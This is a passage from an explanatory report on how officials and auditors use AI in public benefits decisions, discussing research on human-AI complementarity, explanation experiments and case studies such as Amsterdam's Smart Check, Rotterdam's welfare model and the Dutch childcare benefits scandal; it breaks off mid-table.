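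The strongest pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis was that people and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the review tested different tasks with the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy of 73%. Participants identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

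An explanation may work for an experienced caseworker and fail for a new one. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), participants judged whether tutors had responded correctly to students. Written reasons combined with highlighted text improved their accuracy modestly, but in most conditions participants still did worse than the AI alone, which was right 80% of the time. Novices followed the AI more than experts did, which raised their overall accuracy but also led them to accept more of its errors.

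### Newer results for generative AI

Most of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis did not generate text. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover only generative AI, and as of October 2026 their data include 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, with a g of 0.53. Only 171 of the results could show complementary performance, because the other experiments hadn't tested the AI alone. In those 171, the combination did worse on average than the better of the people alone and the AI alone, with a g of −0.35.

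Compared with working alone, people gained more from AI in experiments where it explained its answers. But this doesn't show that the explanations caused the difference. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory because experiments with explanations may also differ from the others in other ways, and because the team tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. The comparison with people working alone also can't show whether explanations help people check the AI's answers. In the benefits example, the official makes more correct decisions with either kind of explanation than the 70 made alone.

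The researchers also relied on AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. They checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. A second AI agent found no incorrect means, standard deviations or sample sizes in the sample it checked, but it may have missed errors because similar models can make similar mistakes.

### An experiment with 200 participants

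Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tested feature-based explanations in *Unveiling the hidden layer*. They recruited 200 people online to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Everyone received an AI recommendation, and 102 participants also saw Shapley shares showing how much features of the car had contributed to the recommendation. The model was 98% accurate on ordinary data, but the researchers altered some inputs so that it was right only half the time. Participants did not learn whether their answers were correct.

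Over the twelve tasks, the AI led each participant to switch from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times on average, and from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times. Its advice therefore did slightly more harm than good, as one would expect from an AI that was no better than a coin toss.

Participants who saw explanations clearly noticed them, rating the amount of explanatory information at 4.24 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.86 among those who saw none. But seeing explanations had a correlation of only 0.04 with helpful switches and 0.11 with harmful ones, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. With 200 people, both correlations could easily be due to chance.

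Participants who found the AI more transparent made more switches of both kinds, and the two associations were almost equally strong (0.174 and 0.173). They also tended to think the AI more competent and to hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful switches. With these attitudes held constant, participants who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can help people scrutinise an AI but can also make them rely on it too much.

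That may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. It randomized only who saw explanations, not who found the AI transparent or competent. Participants rated the AI on these qualities after the twelve tasks, so those who had often followed it may have rated it highly to justify having done so. The experiment is more reliable evidence about the explanations themselves, which participants noticed but which did not measurably improve their decisions.

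### When a team cannot win

Even a good explanation can't help much if the official and the AI make the same mistakes. Suppose the official is still right in 70 of the 100 claims and the AI in 80, but both are wrong in 18 claims instead of 10. Then only the official is right in 2 claims, and only the AI in 12. If the official picked the correct answer every time they disagreed, she would get 82 claims right. With the explanation that helps checking, she adopts 75% of the AI's correct answers and catches 90% of its errors when they disagree. That gave her 84 correct decisions in the original example, but now it gives her just under 79, fewer than the AI's 80.

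*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) proves a theorem based on this idea. The theorem covers every rule that combines two answers using only the answers and how confident each side is. The paper uses the *error correlation* to measure how much the two sides' errors overlap. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same cases. It is about 0.22 in the original 100 claims and about 0.65 in the version with more shared mistakes. Under the model's assumptions, no such rule can beat the better of the two sides when the error correlation is above a certain threshold. When errors overlap heavily, most disagreements occur in cases where both sides are unsure, so their confidence gives little indication of whom to believe.

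An agency can't simply read its threshold off the paper's formula, which is exact only when the human and the AI are equally good and barely better than chance. Most systems worth buying do better than that. Guo and colleagues' predictions of team accuracy closely matched the results on image-recognition tasks, but deciding a benefit claim involves more than recognising an image. An agency should first measure how many mistakes its officials and the AI share. If they share nearly all of them, perhaps because the AI learned from the office's own past decisions, better explanations of the AI's answers will help little.

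The theorem also doesn't cover discussions that produce new answers. An official who reads an explanation and then calls the employer learns something that neither she nor the AI knew. She may then correct some claims that both got wrong, and could get more than 90 of the original 100 right.

Dividing the work between people and AI can also help. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed in 2024, an AI classified images when its confidence was higher than a person's predicted confidence, and people classified the rest. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. But only three experiments in the review assigned separate tasks in advance, and in one of them people wrote better summaries on their own than when they edited the AI's.

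### What accuracy leaves out in public decisions

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object to treating complementary performance as the gold standard. Researchers can calculate it only afterwards, when they know the right answers. An official who opens the 101st claim doesn't yet have the right answer, so she doesn't know whether to follow the AI on it.

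Complementary performance is also a relative measure. An official who is right 40% of the time and an AI that is right 45% of the time achieve it if together they are right 50% of the time, but no agency should accept that level of accuracy. Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy for some people falls. Suppose 20 of the 100 claimants needed an interpreter. The AI alone is right for 16 of them and for 64 of the other 80. Together, the AI and the official are right for 12 and 72. The total rises from 80 to 84, but accuracy for the claimants who needed an interpreter falls from 80% to 60%.

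Ferrario and colleagues propose using past complementary performance as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, along with others such as whether it remains stable after software updates. This is a better use of the measure in government. Where the law requires a human decision, an agency can't replace the official with the AI just because the AI scores 80 alone and the two score 78 together. But the agency can treat the gap as a sign that officials are rejecting too many of the AI's correct answers or missing too many of its errors.

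Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Wrongly ordering a claimant to repay money may leave her unable to pay her rent, while missing a small overpayment costs the office little. Suppose officials make 10 wrongful recoveries and miss 6 overpayments with one explanation, and make 4 and miss 16 with another. The first explanation leads to fewer errors, 16 against 20. But if the office counts a wrongful recovery as five times as bad as a missed overpayment, the first scores 56 and the second 36, so the second is better. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measures that weight errors by their seriousness, but experiments can't determine the weights. Someone with political or legal responsibility has to set them, preferably before seeing which explanation scores better under them.

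An agency needs to measure consistency separately from accuracy, because two officials who each decide 84 of 100 yes-or-no claims correctly may still disagree on as many as 32 of them if they make their mistakes on different claims. Claimants in the same situation would then get different results depending on which official decided their claim. An agency can measure consistency by giving the same claims to several officials. It shouldn't aim for consistency alone, because officials who always follow the AI will always agree with each other, even when the AI is wrong.

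Explanations also take time to read. If the explanation that helps with checking adds five minutes to each claim, 100 claims take more than eight extra hours. The official makes 6 more correct decisions than she would with the AI's answer alone, so each additional correct decision takes about 83 minutes. That may be worthwhile for decisions about someone's housing but not for parking permits, especially if other applicants have to wait longer. Ferrario and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the resources an improvement requires as well as its size.

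The hardest cases to test are those with no agreed right answer. Researchers can check a car's price against a list, but two experienced officials may disagree in good faith about whether repayment would cause a family "hardship". If researchers use past decisions as the answer key, they reward officials for repeating past practice, including its mistakes. If they use appeal results, they leave out everyone who didn't appeal. A panel of experienced reviewers who haven't seen the AI's output is usually a better benchmark, and how often its members disagree shows how much room the cases leave for judgement.

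Even when a case has no single right answer, reviewers can check whether the official got the facts right, applied the correct provision and gave reasons that support the outcome. The agency can also compare how often officials find hardship with and without the AI. If the rate falls from 40% to 25% after the agency introduces an assistant, the assistant has made the policy stricter without anyone deciding to, even if each refusal is lawful on its own.

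## What must be explained to those who approve and audit a system?

Managers who approve an AI system and auditors who check it later have to judge how it performs across all cases. Much of what they need to know lies outside the model, such as who labelled the past cases and what happened to the people it flagged.

### What a manager needs to know before approval

The *target variable* is what a model learns to predict, and it often differs from what the agency wants to know. A benefits office wants to find overpayments, but it may only have records of which claims caseworkers thought suspicious, and a model trained on those records predicts suspicion rather than overpayment. The manager should therefore ask for the target in plain words, such as "a caseworker sent this claim to an investigator", and consider whether she would act on a prediction of that.

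She also has to know where the data came from. Old records show outcomes only for claims that somebody investigated. Definitions can also change, so an "income change" recorded in 2019 may not mean the same thing as one recorded in 2025.

The manager should ask who each kind of error would harm. The acceptable number of wrong flags depends on what officials will do in response, since a phone call does less harm than an unannounced home visit.

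Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) report in *The Situate AI Guidebook* that Michigan's unemployment agency used a fraud detection system for more than two years before realising that the system had falsely flagged over 90% of its cases. They argue that many such failures result from the choice of problem, which later adjustments to the model can't fix.

### How the Situate AI Guidebook works

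The guidebook helps agencies decide whether to build or buy a proposed tool at all. Kawakami and colleagues developed it between November 2022 and June 2023 with 32 people from four US agencies and three community advocacy groups. The participants were seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven frontline workers and eleven community advocates. Some of the frontline workers were social work students with field experience, because the agencies could offer only a few of their own staff.

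In each session, participants listed the questions they thought an agency should discuss before going ahead. They saw the questions from earlier sessions only after writing their own, so that the earlier questions would not influence them. The researchers merged duplicates between sessions, and later participants also commented on a draft of the process.

The result was 132 questions on four topics: 52 on goals and intended use, 38 on social and legal matters, 18 on data and modelling, and 24 on how the agency will run the tool. One question is what problems the tool would cause elsewhere if it achieved its target perfectly. For example, leaders had asked for a model to find fraud among people nobody suspected, and an analyst realised that it would produce more referrals than the agency could investigate.

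The proposed process has four stages:

1. A facilitator chooses the topics and invites the people who should discuss them.
2. The group selects questions, discusses them and notes disagreements and missing information.
3. The facilitator writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, any follow-up tasks and the main counter-arguments.
4. The agency publishes the report, collects comments and states how it will respond.

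The researchers at first required the group to agree on a recommendation, but dropped the requirement after participants called it impractical. Some frontline workers wanted to meet separately first because they might not feel able to contradict their managers.

Kawakami and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how well the guidebook works in practice. Its questions have no pass mark, so an agency could discuss all 132 and still approve a bad tool. The written counter-arguments may be its most useful part, because an auditor can compare them with what later happened. An agency could also reuse its answers in an impact assessment where the law requires one.

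### Why case-level explanations can hide a skewed error rate

Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 claims at the benefits office, 800 from people born in the country and 200 from people born abroad. The program flagged 120 of the claims. Each flagged claim scored 45 points for the same three entries: a changed income, two addresses and a missing document. The auditor could read all 120 explanations, find every one accurate and notice nothing wrong.

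The office then investigates all 1,000 claims, with these results:

| Claims | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid, flagged | 60 | 20 |
| Overpaid, not flagged | 40 | 5 |
| Paid correctly, flagged | 20 | 20 |
| Paid correctly, not flagged | 680 | 155 |
| Total | 800 | 200 |

Overpayments are equally common among claimants born abroad and other claimants, at one claim in eight. But the program flagged 20 of the 175 correctly paid claimants born abroad (11.4%) and 20 of the 700 others (2.9%). A correctly paid claimant was therefore four times as likely to face a needless investigation if she was born abroad. This may be because recent arrivals more often register at a relative's address and wait longer for documents.

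None of this appears in the explanations, because they don't state where the claimant was born or whether the flag was right. They also don't cover the 880 claims that the program didn't flag. An office usually can't investigate every claim, but it can check a random sample of the unflagged ones.

The auditor also has to choose which error rates to compare. The *false positive rate* is the share of correctly paid claimants whom the program flags. The *false discovery rate* is the share of flags that are wrong. If $p$ is the share of claims with an overpayment, $D$ the false discovery rate and $T$ the share of overpayments that the program finds, then

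$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{D}{1-D} \times T$$

For claimants born in the country, this gives 1/7 × 1/3 × 0.6, or 2.9%. If overpayments were twice as common in another group, and the program had the same false discovery rate there and found the same share of overpayments, the false positive rate would be 1/3 × 1/3 × 0.6, or 6.7%. When the true rates differ, an imperfect program generally can't treat both groups equally on all these measures, so someone has to decide which measure matters most.

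### What records an audit needs

For each case, the log should contain the inputs, the score, the threshold, the model version, and what the official saw and did. The auditor can use these entries to calculate the *override rate*, how often officials depart from the output. A rate of 2% may mean that the program is nearly always right or that nobody checks it. To find out which, experienced reviewers can decide a sample of cases again without seeing the output. The auditor should also compare override rates between groups, since a gap may be a sign of selective adherence.

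The agency needs a dated list of changes to the system as well. If it retrained the model or lowered the threshold in June, an error rate for the whole year would combine results from two different systems.

An audit of Dutch student grants shows how to use such records. From 2012 to 2023, the agency that pays the grants used a simple rule-based risk profile to help choose which students to check. According to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), the profile contributed to indirect discrimination, even though anyone could have read its rules. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that tests algorithms for bias, examined students' migration background at successive steps: the initial group of students, the risk profile, manual selection and objections. It also measured how far staff followed the algorithm's prediction. An auditor who looks at each step can see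 whether a disparity comes from the program or from the staff who use it.

Agencies often don't hold the demographic data needed to compare groups. In this case Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied data for the audit. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* also proposes a method that works without demographic data, in which a program searches for sets of similar cases that the algorithm treats differently. A person still has to judge whether any difference amounts to discrimination.

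Outsiders can learn about some systems from an *algorithm register*, a public list of the algorithms that agencies use. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Dutch national register listed 674 algorithms at the end of 2024. Eighty of these processed data for social welfare, and 28 of the 80 were used to detect fraud. A register helps people find out that a system exists, but an entry may describe what the agency expected from the system and omit how it performed.

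### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, caseworkers screen welfare applications and send doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. Harry Bodaar, the city's welfare policy adviser, said that investigators often find no wrongdoing in more than half of the cases (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025, *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*). The city developed a program called Smart Check to take over the screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of them. According to a prediction in one document, the program would spare 125 residents an investigation and save €2.4 million a year.

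The city chose an *explainable boosting machine*, an additive model that gives each input its own curve, so staff could see which facts had led to a flag. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, part of a 2025 investigation by journalists who had access to the system, describes the choice as one of several steps the city took to follow guidelines on responsible AI. The model used 15 inputs, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes because they can act as a proxy for ethnicity.

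The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had this label, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of the people they screened, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. A manager who had seen both figures would have had reason to expect the model to flag too many applications.

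A council of 15 people, including welfare recipients and their advocates, reviewed the plans from late 2021. It persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council stopped cooperating because it believed the experiment violated citizens' fundamental rights. It also thought the program was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The summary from Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) mentions the council's "valuable input" but not its opposition.

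Before the live pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The results for the first model show how much depends on the choice of measure:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
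| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the second measure and harder on everyone else by the other three. The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Applicants with a non-Western nationality fared worst by that measure, and were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western nationality.

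To correct this, the city changed how much each training case counted. Among applications that had deserved an investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western nationalities. Among the other applications, it did the opposite. The gap between the Western and non-Western groups nearly disappeared, but the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of wrong flags grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and others.

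The formula shows that an agency can't usually equalise every measure, but a more accurate model could still narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the problem in calling such trade-offs mathematically inevitable when the groups' true rates differ.

In the live pilot, which ran for a few months in 2023, the model screened about 1,600 real applications. The number of investigations rose instead of falling, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. In late November 2023, the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project. He told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with such large biases.

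The model probably flagged too many applications because its threshold was too low for real life, where a far smaller share of cases is worth investigating than in its training data. The city could have raised the threshold. Nobody has explained why the bias reversed. With only 1,600 applications, some of the differences may be due to chance.

Accounts of the pilot also disagree on who screened applications, which matters for any audit. Braun and colleagues report that a person reviewed every application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If Lighthouse Reports is correct, the city could not tell whether caseworkers would have treated the same applicants more fairly. Earlier tests had found that caseworkers wrongly selected women and Dutch applicants more often, and the city went back to screening by caseworkers when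 it dropped the model.

Amsterdam's project failed even though its model was readable. The model's curves could not have shown that it would wrongly flag more women, since sex was not an input. The city discovered this by comparing results between groups. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts argues that one can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. Amsterdam's earlier test found one bias before it could harm applicants, but it did not predict the one in the live pilot. An agency therefore needs to test a system both before and during live use, and it needs a manager with the authority to stop the system.

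The records were good but incomplete. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual files, so the journalists wrote tests that officials ran on the real data. When the city repeated parts of its analysis, it couldn't reproduce the original split between training and test data. Some figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in the city's published bias report.

The Algorithm Register's public entry for Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, gives the system's purpose, its data and the steps at which employees check a flag. It lists the system as out of use. But in September 2025, almost two years after the city ended the project, the entry still described the model as better than staff at choosing applications to investigate and as treating applicants more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. It did not include the pilot's results.

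### Accurate models or readable ones?

A manager may have to choose between a readable model and a more accurate opaque one. The case for accuracy is that errors harm people whether or not anyone can explain them. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long used treatments such as aspirin without knowing how they worked, because trials showed that they were effective. On this view, an agency should test the models thoroughly and use the one that makes the fewest serious mistakes. Sweden's employment service, for example, has used an opaque model, a neural network, to assess jobseekers.

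The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued the opposite in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). With well-prepared data in tables, which is what most agencies have, she argued that readable models are often about as accurate as complex ones. A separate explanation of an opaque model also can't be entirely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the model. Buszydlik and colleagues cite her warning that such explanations are "likely to perpetuate bad practice", and add that the explanations can make a model look well designed and draw attention away from a poor choice of inputs.

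Both sides assume that people understand some types of model better than others. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested this in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), using models for two policy problems. They asked people to predict a model's output, identify its most important input and rate their own understanding. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and opaque models with added explanations could be as easy to understand as readable ones. One possible reason is that more information about a model confused people.

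Bell and colleagues' study is a good argument against choosing a model by its type alone. A welfare model in Rotterdam used 315 inputs, and Buszydlik and colleagues point out that even a simple logistic regression with that many inputs would be impossible to follow. But Bell and colleagues measured how well people understood the models, and officials who understand a model don't necessarily make better decisions with it.

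Defenders of readable models also reply that an opaque model can lead to worse final decisions, even when it is more accurate, because it weakens oversight. Suppose an official reviews a model's answers on 100 claims, and an opaque model gets 83 right while a readable one gets 80. With the opaque model, she catches 2 errors and rejects 3 correct answers, so 82 decisions are right. With the readable one, she catches 9 errors and rejects 5 correct answers, so 84 are right.

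This reply is sound in principle, but it depends on officials catching more errors. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant average benefit from explanations, so an agency can't assume that a readable model will help officials catch them. Developers and auditors may benefit more than officials. In the police example from Amarasinghe and colleagues, an explanation exposed an input that would not have been available at the time of the prediction.

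Amsterdam's pilot doesn't show whether a readable or an opaque model works better, because the city didn't run an opaque model on the same applications. An agency that can choose between them should try both with its own officials and compare the final decisions. If the results are equally good, it should use the readable model, since that is easier to correct and defend. A gain in accuracy is a stronger argument for an opaque model when officials can check each output directly. For example, an inspector can test a flagged house for lead, but a child welfare worker has no such test for a forecast of harm.

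### When people disagree about values

People may understand a system well and still object to it. *The Perils and Pitfalls of Explainable AI* (De Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen, 2022) argues that governments often face problems where the facts are ambiguous and people disagree about which values should guide the decision. An explanation may then give opponents more to dispute, such as the choice of data or the weight given to each kind of error.

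Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients, for example, discussed the inputs and secured changes, then rejected the whole experiment. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, asked whether a government may use data on people's past behaviour to judge their future behaviour at all. Describing the 15 inputs could not answer that question. IJmker, a city councillor, worried that officials had set these questions aside as philosophical or political, when the city first had to decide what it thought of profiling.

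De Bruijn and colleagues suggest explaining the whole decision process and not only the algorithm, involving the people affected, and using competing algorithms to show how different assumptions change the result. Their three cases illustrate the problem but don't test whether these remedies work. Amsterdam involved the people affected and still didn't win them over. An agency can at least record who made each choice about values and why, so that voters and their representatives know whom to hold responsible.

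### Which hazards could explanation have reduced?

Buszydlik and colleagues examined what explanations could have achieved in Rotterdam. From about 2017 until 2021, the city used an opaque model to help choose which welfare recipients to re-examine, and in 2019 it led to 22% of fraud investigations. Using a method from safety engineering, the researchers mapped who was supposed to control each part of the process and looked for ways that control could fail, such as someone acting too late or not at all. For each hazard, they asked whether even the best possible explanation would help.

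| Hazard | Could explanations reduce it? |
|---|---|
| Poor or biased data | No, experts have to decide which inputs are acceptable |
| Staff misread or can't correct the model's output | Yes, partly |
| Recipients don't learn that a model selected them | No, the city has to tell them |
| Complaints come late or are hard to make | Yes, partly |
| The model keeps selecting people whom investigators have already cleared | No, the city has to change the selection process |

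Explanations faced large practical obstacles even for the hazards they could reduce. The 315 inputs form 49,455 pairs, so staff could examine only a fraction of the ways inputs combine. One method produced counterfactual explanations that changed up to 70 inputs at once, which no welfare recipient could do.

The repeated investigations are the clearest example of a problem that a better explanation doesn't solve. If a recipient's circumstances stay the same, an accurate model will give her the same high score next time, and an accurate explanation will list the same causes. Before opening a new case, staff could protect her by checking when the city last investigated her.

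The analysis covers one city and relies on published documents, so it identifies what could have gone wrong but not how often it did. It also doesn't weigh the hazards by severity. The two-out-of-five figure therefore doesn't mean that explanations could have prevented 40% of the harm. A manager can still use the same method before approving a system, by listing what could go wrong and naming the person who would have to prevent it.

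## What do officials need when AI selects cases or helps gather facts?

Once an agency has approved a system, caseworkers see its output one file at a time. A caseworker who opens a flagged claim must decide what to look for and later judge whether the file contains enough to settle the claim.

### What a flag shows and what it doesn't

The benefits office in the last section investigated 120 flagged claims and found that 40 of the claimants had received the right amount. A flag therefore doesn't prove that the office overpaid a claimant, let alone that she caused an overpayment or meant to deceive anyone. Her correspondence may show who caused an overpayment, but officials need separate evidence that she meant to deceive.

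If the office shows the caseworker only the score, he doesn't know what raised it, so he can't tell what to look for or when he has cleared the claimant. He may then ask her for every document he can think of, or keep the file open in case something turns up.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

About 583,000 Dutch households received childcare benefit in 2020, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the country's data protection authority. The tax authorities pay the benefit in advance and work out the final amount later. From 2013 they used a self-learning model to estimate the risk that an application was inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model scored each application by adding up points for several dozen risk factors. The authorities approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil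 servant for manual review.

The civil servant who reviewed the application received no information about why its score was high, according to Amnesty International, which cites the data protection authority's July 2020 investigation report. The civil servant could still label the applicant a fraudster, even if the error was small.

The authorities suspended a family's payments as soon as the model selected the family. Officials then asked the parents for more evidence, but the authorities consistently refused to say which information was wrong or which document was missing. If reviewers had known what raised the score, they might have been able to ask for something specific. But since the authorities were refusing to explain their decisions at all, better-informed reviewers might still have told the parents nothing.

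One risk factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The government later argued that this did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor, but Amnesty International rejects that argument because not being a Dutch citizen raised the score. A reviewer who saw that factor on the screen might have objected that it had no bearing on whether the application was accurate, while another might have taken it as a good reason for suspicion. For example, after an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

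The rules caused much of the harm, and a clear explanation of each score would not have changed them. Amnesty International does not attribute all the harm to the model. The authorities could reclaim all the benefits a family had received over a missing signature or a late payment to the childcare provider. They also assumed, without checking, that anyone labelled a fraudster who owed more than €3,000 had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and denied them the right to repay in instalments. They wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

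### When a stated reason steers the inquiry

But a caseworker who is told why a case was flagged may look mainly for evidence that fits that reason. Suppose the note on a claimant's file reads "suspected undeclared income". The caseworker may then mistake a transfer from the claimant's sister for wages. He may also stop once he finds something that fits, and never check whether the office owes the claimant money from another month.

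Vague reasons for selecting a case are especially risky because almost anything can confirm them. Denmark uses an algorithm called Really Single to predict the relationship status of people who receive pensions and childcare benefits. One of its inputs is an "unusual" or "atypical" living pattern, and Amnesty International objects that nobody has made clear what that means. An official looking for an unusual pattern can find one in any household where a grandmother lives with the family or a husband works away during the week.

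The office can reduce this danger by describing a discrepancy and asking a question that could be answered either way. For the claimant with the March pay rise, the note might read: "Payslips show higher pay from March. Our record changes in May. When did she tell us?" It could add that in a third of earlier flags of this kind, the person had received the right amount. The caseworker still knows where to look, but an answer in the claimant's favour would also settle the question. It is unclear whether this wording works better, but the office could find out by giving two groups of caseworkers the same files with different notes and comparing their findings.

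### An assistant that drafts questions in Colorado

The Colorado Department of Labor and Employment decides claims for unemployment insurance, which supports people who lost their job through no fault of their own. An adjudicator compares the claimant's account with the employer's and sends follow-up questions if the accounts conflict or leave something out. This can take weeks. Many adjudicators keep their own lists of questions, which they copy and adapt for each claim. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for this work and tested it with the department.

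The assistant consists of two language models. The first reads the initial claim and suggests topics to follow up, such as "accusation of falling asleep on night shift". The adjudicator picks from these topics and can add her own instructions. The second model then drafts the questions, which she can edit, delete or add to.

The researchers trained the drafting model on 46,000 examples from claims handled by adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced. A larger model first improved the wording of the old questions. The old files contained no instructions, so other models wrote instructions that could have produced those questions. Claimants' data had to stay on the department's secure systems, so the team used a small open model that could run there. The assistant did not propose an outcome, and the trial did not test explanations of its suggestions.

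Eight adjudicators worked on 200 old claims from people who had quit their jobs. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the assistant and two without. Every adjudicator worked with the assistant one week and without it the next, so the researchers could compare each person's work under both conditions. The trial produced 788 drafts.

Six members of the department's quality assurance team and senior management then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the one that would be better to send to a real person. They saw drafts from both arms of the trial, unedited drafts from the model, and the questionnaires the department had originally sent. In the table, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference.

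| Comparison | Number of comparisons | What the reviewers preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with assistant or adjudicator alone | 750 | No clear preference (p = 0.37) |
| Adjudicator with assistant or model alone | 202 | Adjudicator with assistant (p < 0.001) |
| Model alone or historical questionnaire | 90 | Model 54%, historical 31%, equal 14% (p = 0.1) |
| Adjudicator alone or historical questionnaire | 105 | Adjudicator 56%, historical 26% (p = 0.001) |

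The assistant did not save time either. Drafting took an average of 4 seconds less with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.8). Adjudicators decided to send questions in 87% of claims with or without the assistant, but they asked an average of 4.3 questions with it and 3.8 without it. Claimants and employers would therefore have had slightly more questions to answer, even though reviewers did not consider the questionnaires better.

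### Why the assistant looked better than it was

All eight adjudicators called the assistant somewhat or very useful. Six said they would use it regularly and two sometimes, and five rated its draft questions very good or excellent. But only half thought it saved time, and all eight said they had to edit the drafts. In easy claims, the assistant helped them confirm quickly that there was little to do. In complex ones, refining the draft took as long as writing one would have. The ratings therefore don't contradict the trial.

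The comparison with historical questionnaires is also misleading because it doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Reviewers preferred the model's drafts to the old questionnaires, but adjudicators working without the assistant beat the old questionnaires by an even wider margin, so something other than AI must have made the difference. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the participants may have been more skilled than the average adjudicator, may have benefited from having no backlog and seeing the relevant information on one screen, or may have taken more care because they were in a study. A department that compared only assisted drafts with old ones could have credited the assistant with the effect of any of these factors.

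Two adjudicators did seem to benefit. They said the assistant often helped them find new topics, and they asked 1.1 more questions on average when they used it. Their unaided drafts had been weaker than their colleagues', and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts they wrote with the assistant. The assistant may help less skilled staff catch up and make the work more consistent. But this evidence comes from only two people, whom the researchers grouped together based on the adjudicators' survey answers, so it supports running another trial with new staff before buying the tool.

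The trial could also have missed a small overall benefit, because it had only eight adjudicators, whom the department did not choose at random, and a stronger model might do better. Magesh and colleagues found little sign that adjudicators relied too much on the assistant, whose drafts they sent unchanged only 22% of the time and almost never discarded. But an adjudicator who edits a draft heavily may still miss a topic the model failed to suggest. Because the claims were old, nobody received the new questions, so the trial can't show whether better questions would have led to more correct decisions.

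### Right and wrong suggestions about food assistance

A fact-finding tool can also help staff find the rules that apply. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested how the accuracy of such a tool affects the people who use it. The participants were 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who advise clients and help them apply for benefits but do not decide claims.

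Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. The researchers based the questions on errors that government reviewers had found in real cases, and two experts confirmed each answer. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion with each one. The researchers put these suggestions into the test in advance and controlled which were correct. This let them set the chatbot's overall accuracy at ten levels from 53% to 100%, but they did not vary explanations.

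The caseworkers got 49% of the questions right without help. Their accuracy rose to 57% with chatbots that were 53–73% accurate, to 73% with chatbots that were 80–93% accurate, and to 76% with chatbots that were 96–100% accurate. Gosciak and colleagues call the levelling off above about 80% chatbot accuracy the "AI underreliance plateau", because the caseworkers ignored many correct suggestions. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored only 65%.

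Wrong suggestions did a lot of damage. The researchers measured this on 35 questions for which some participants had seen a wrong suggestion:

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
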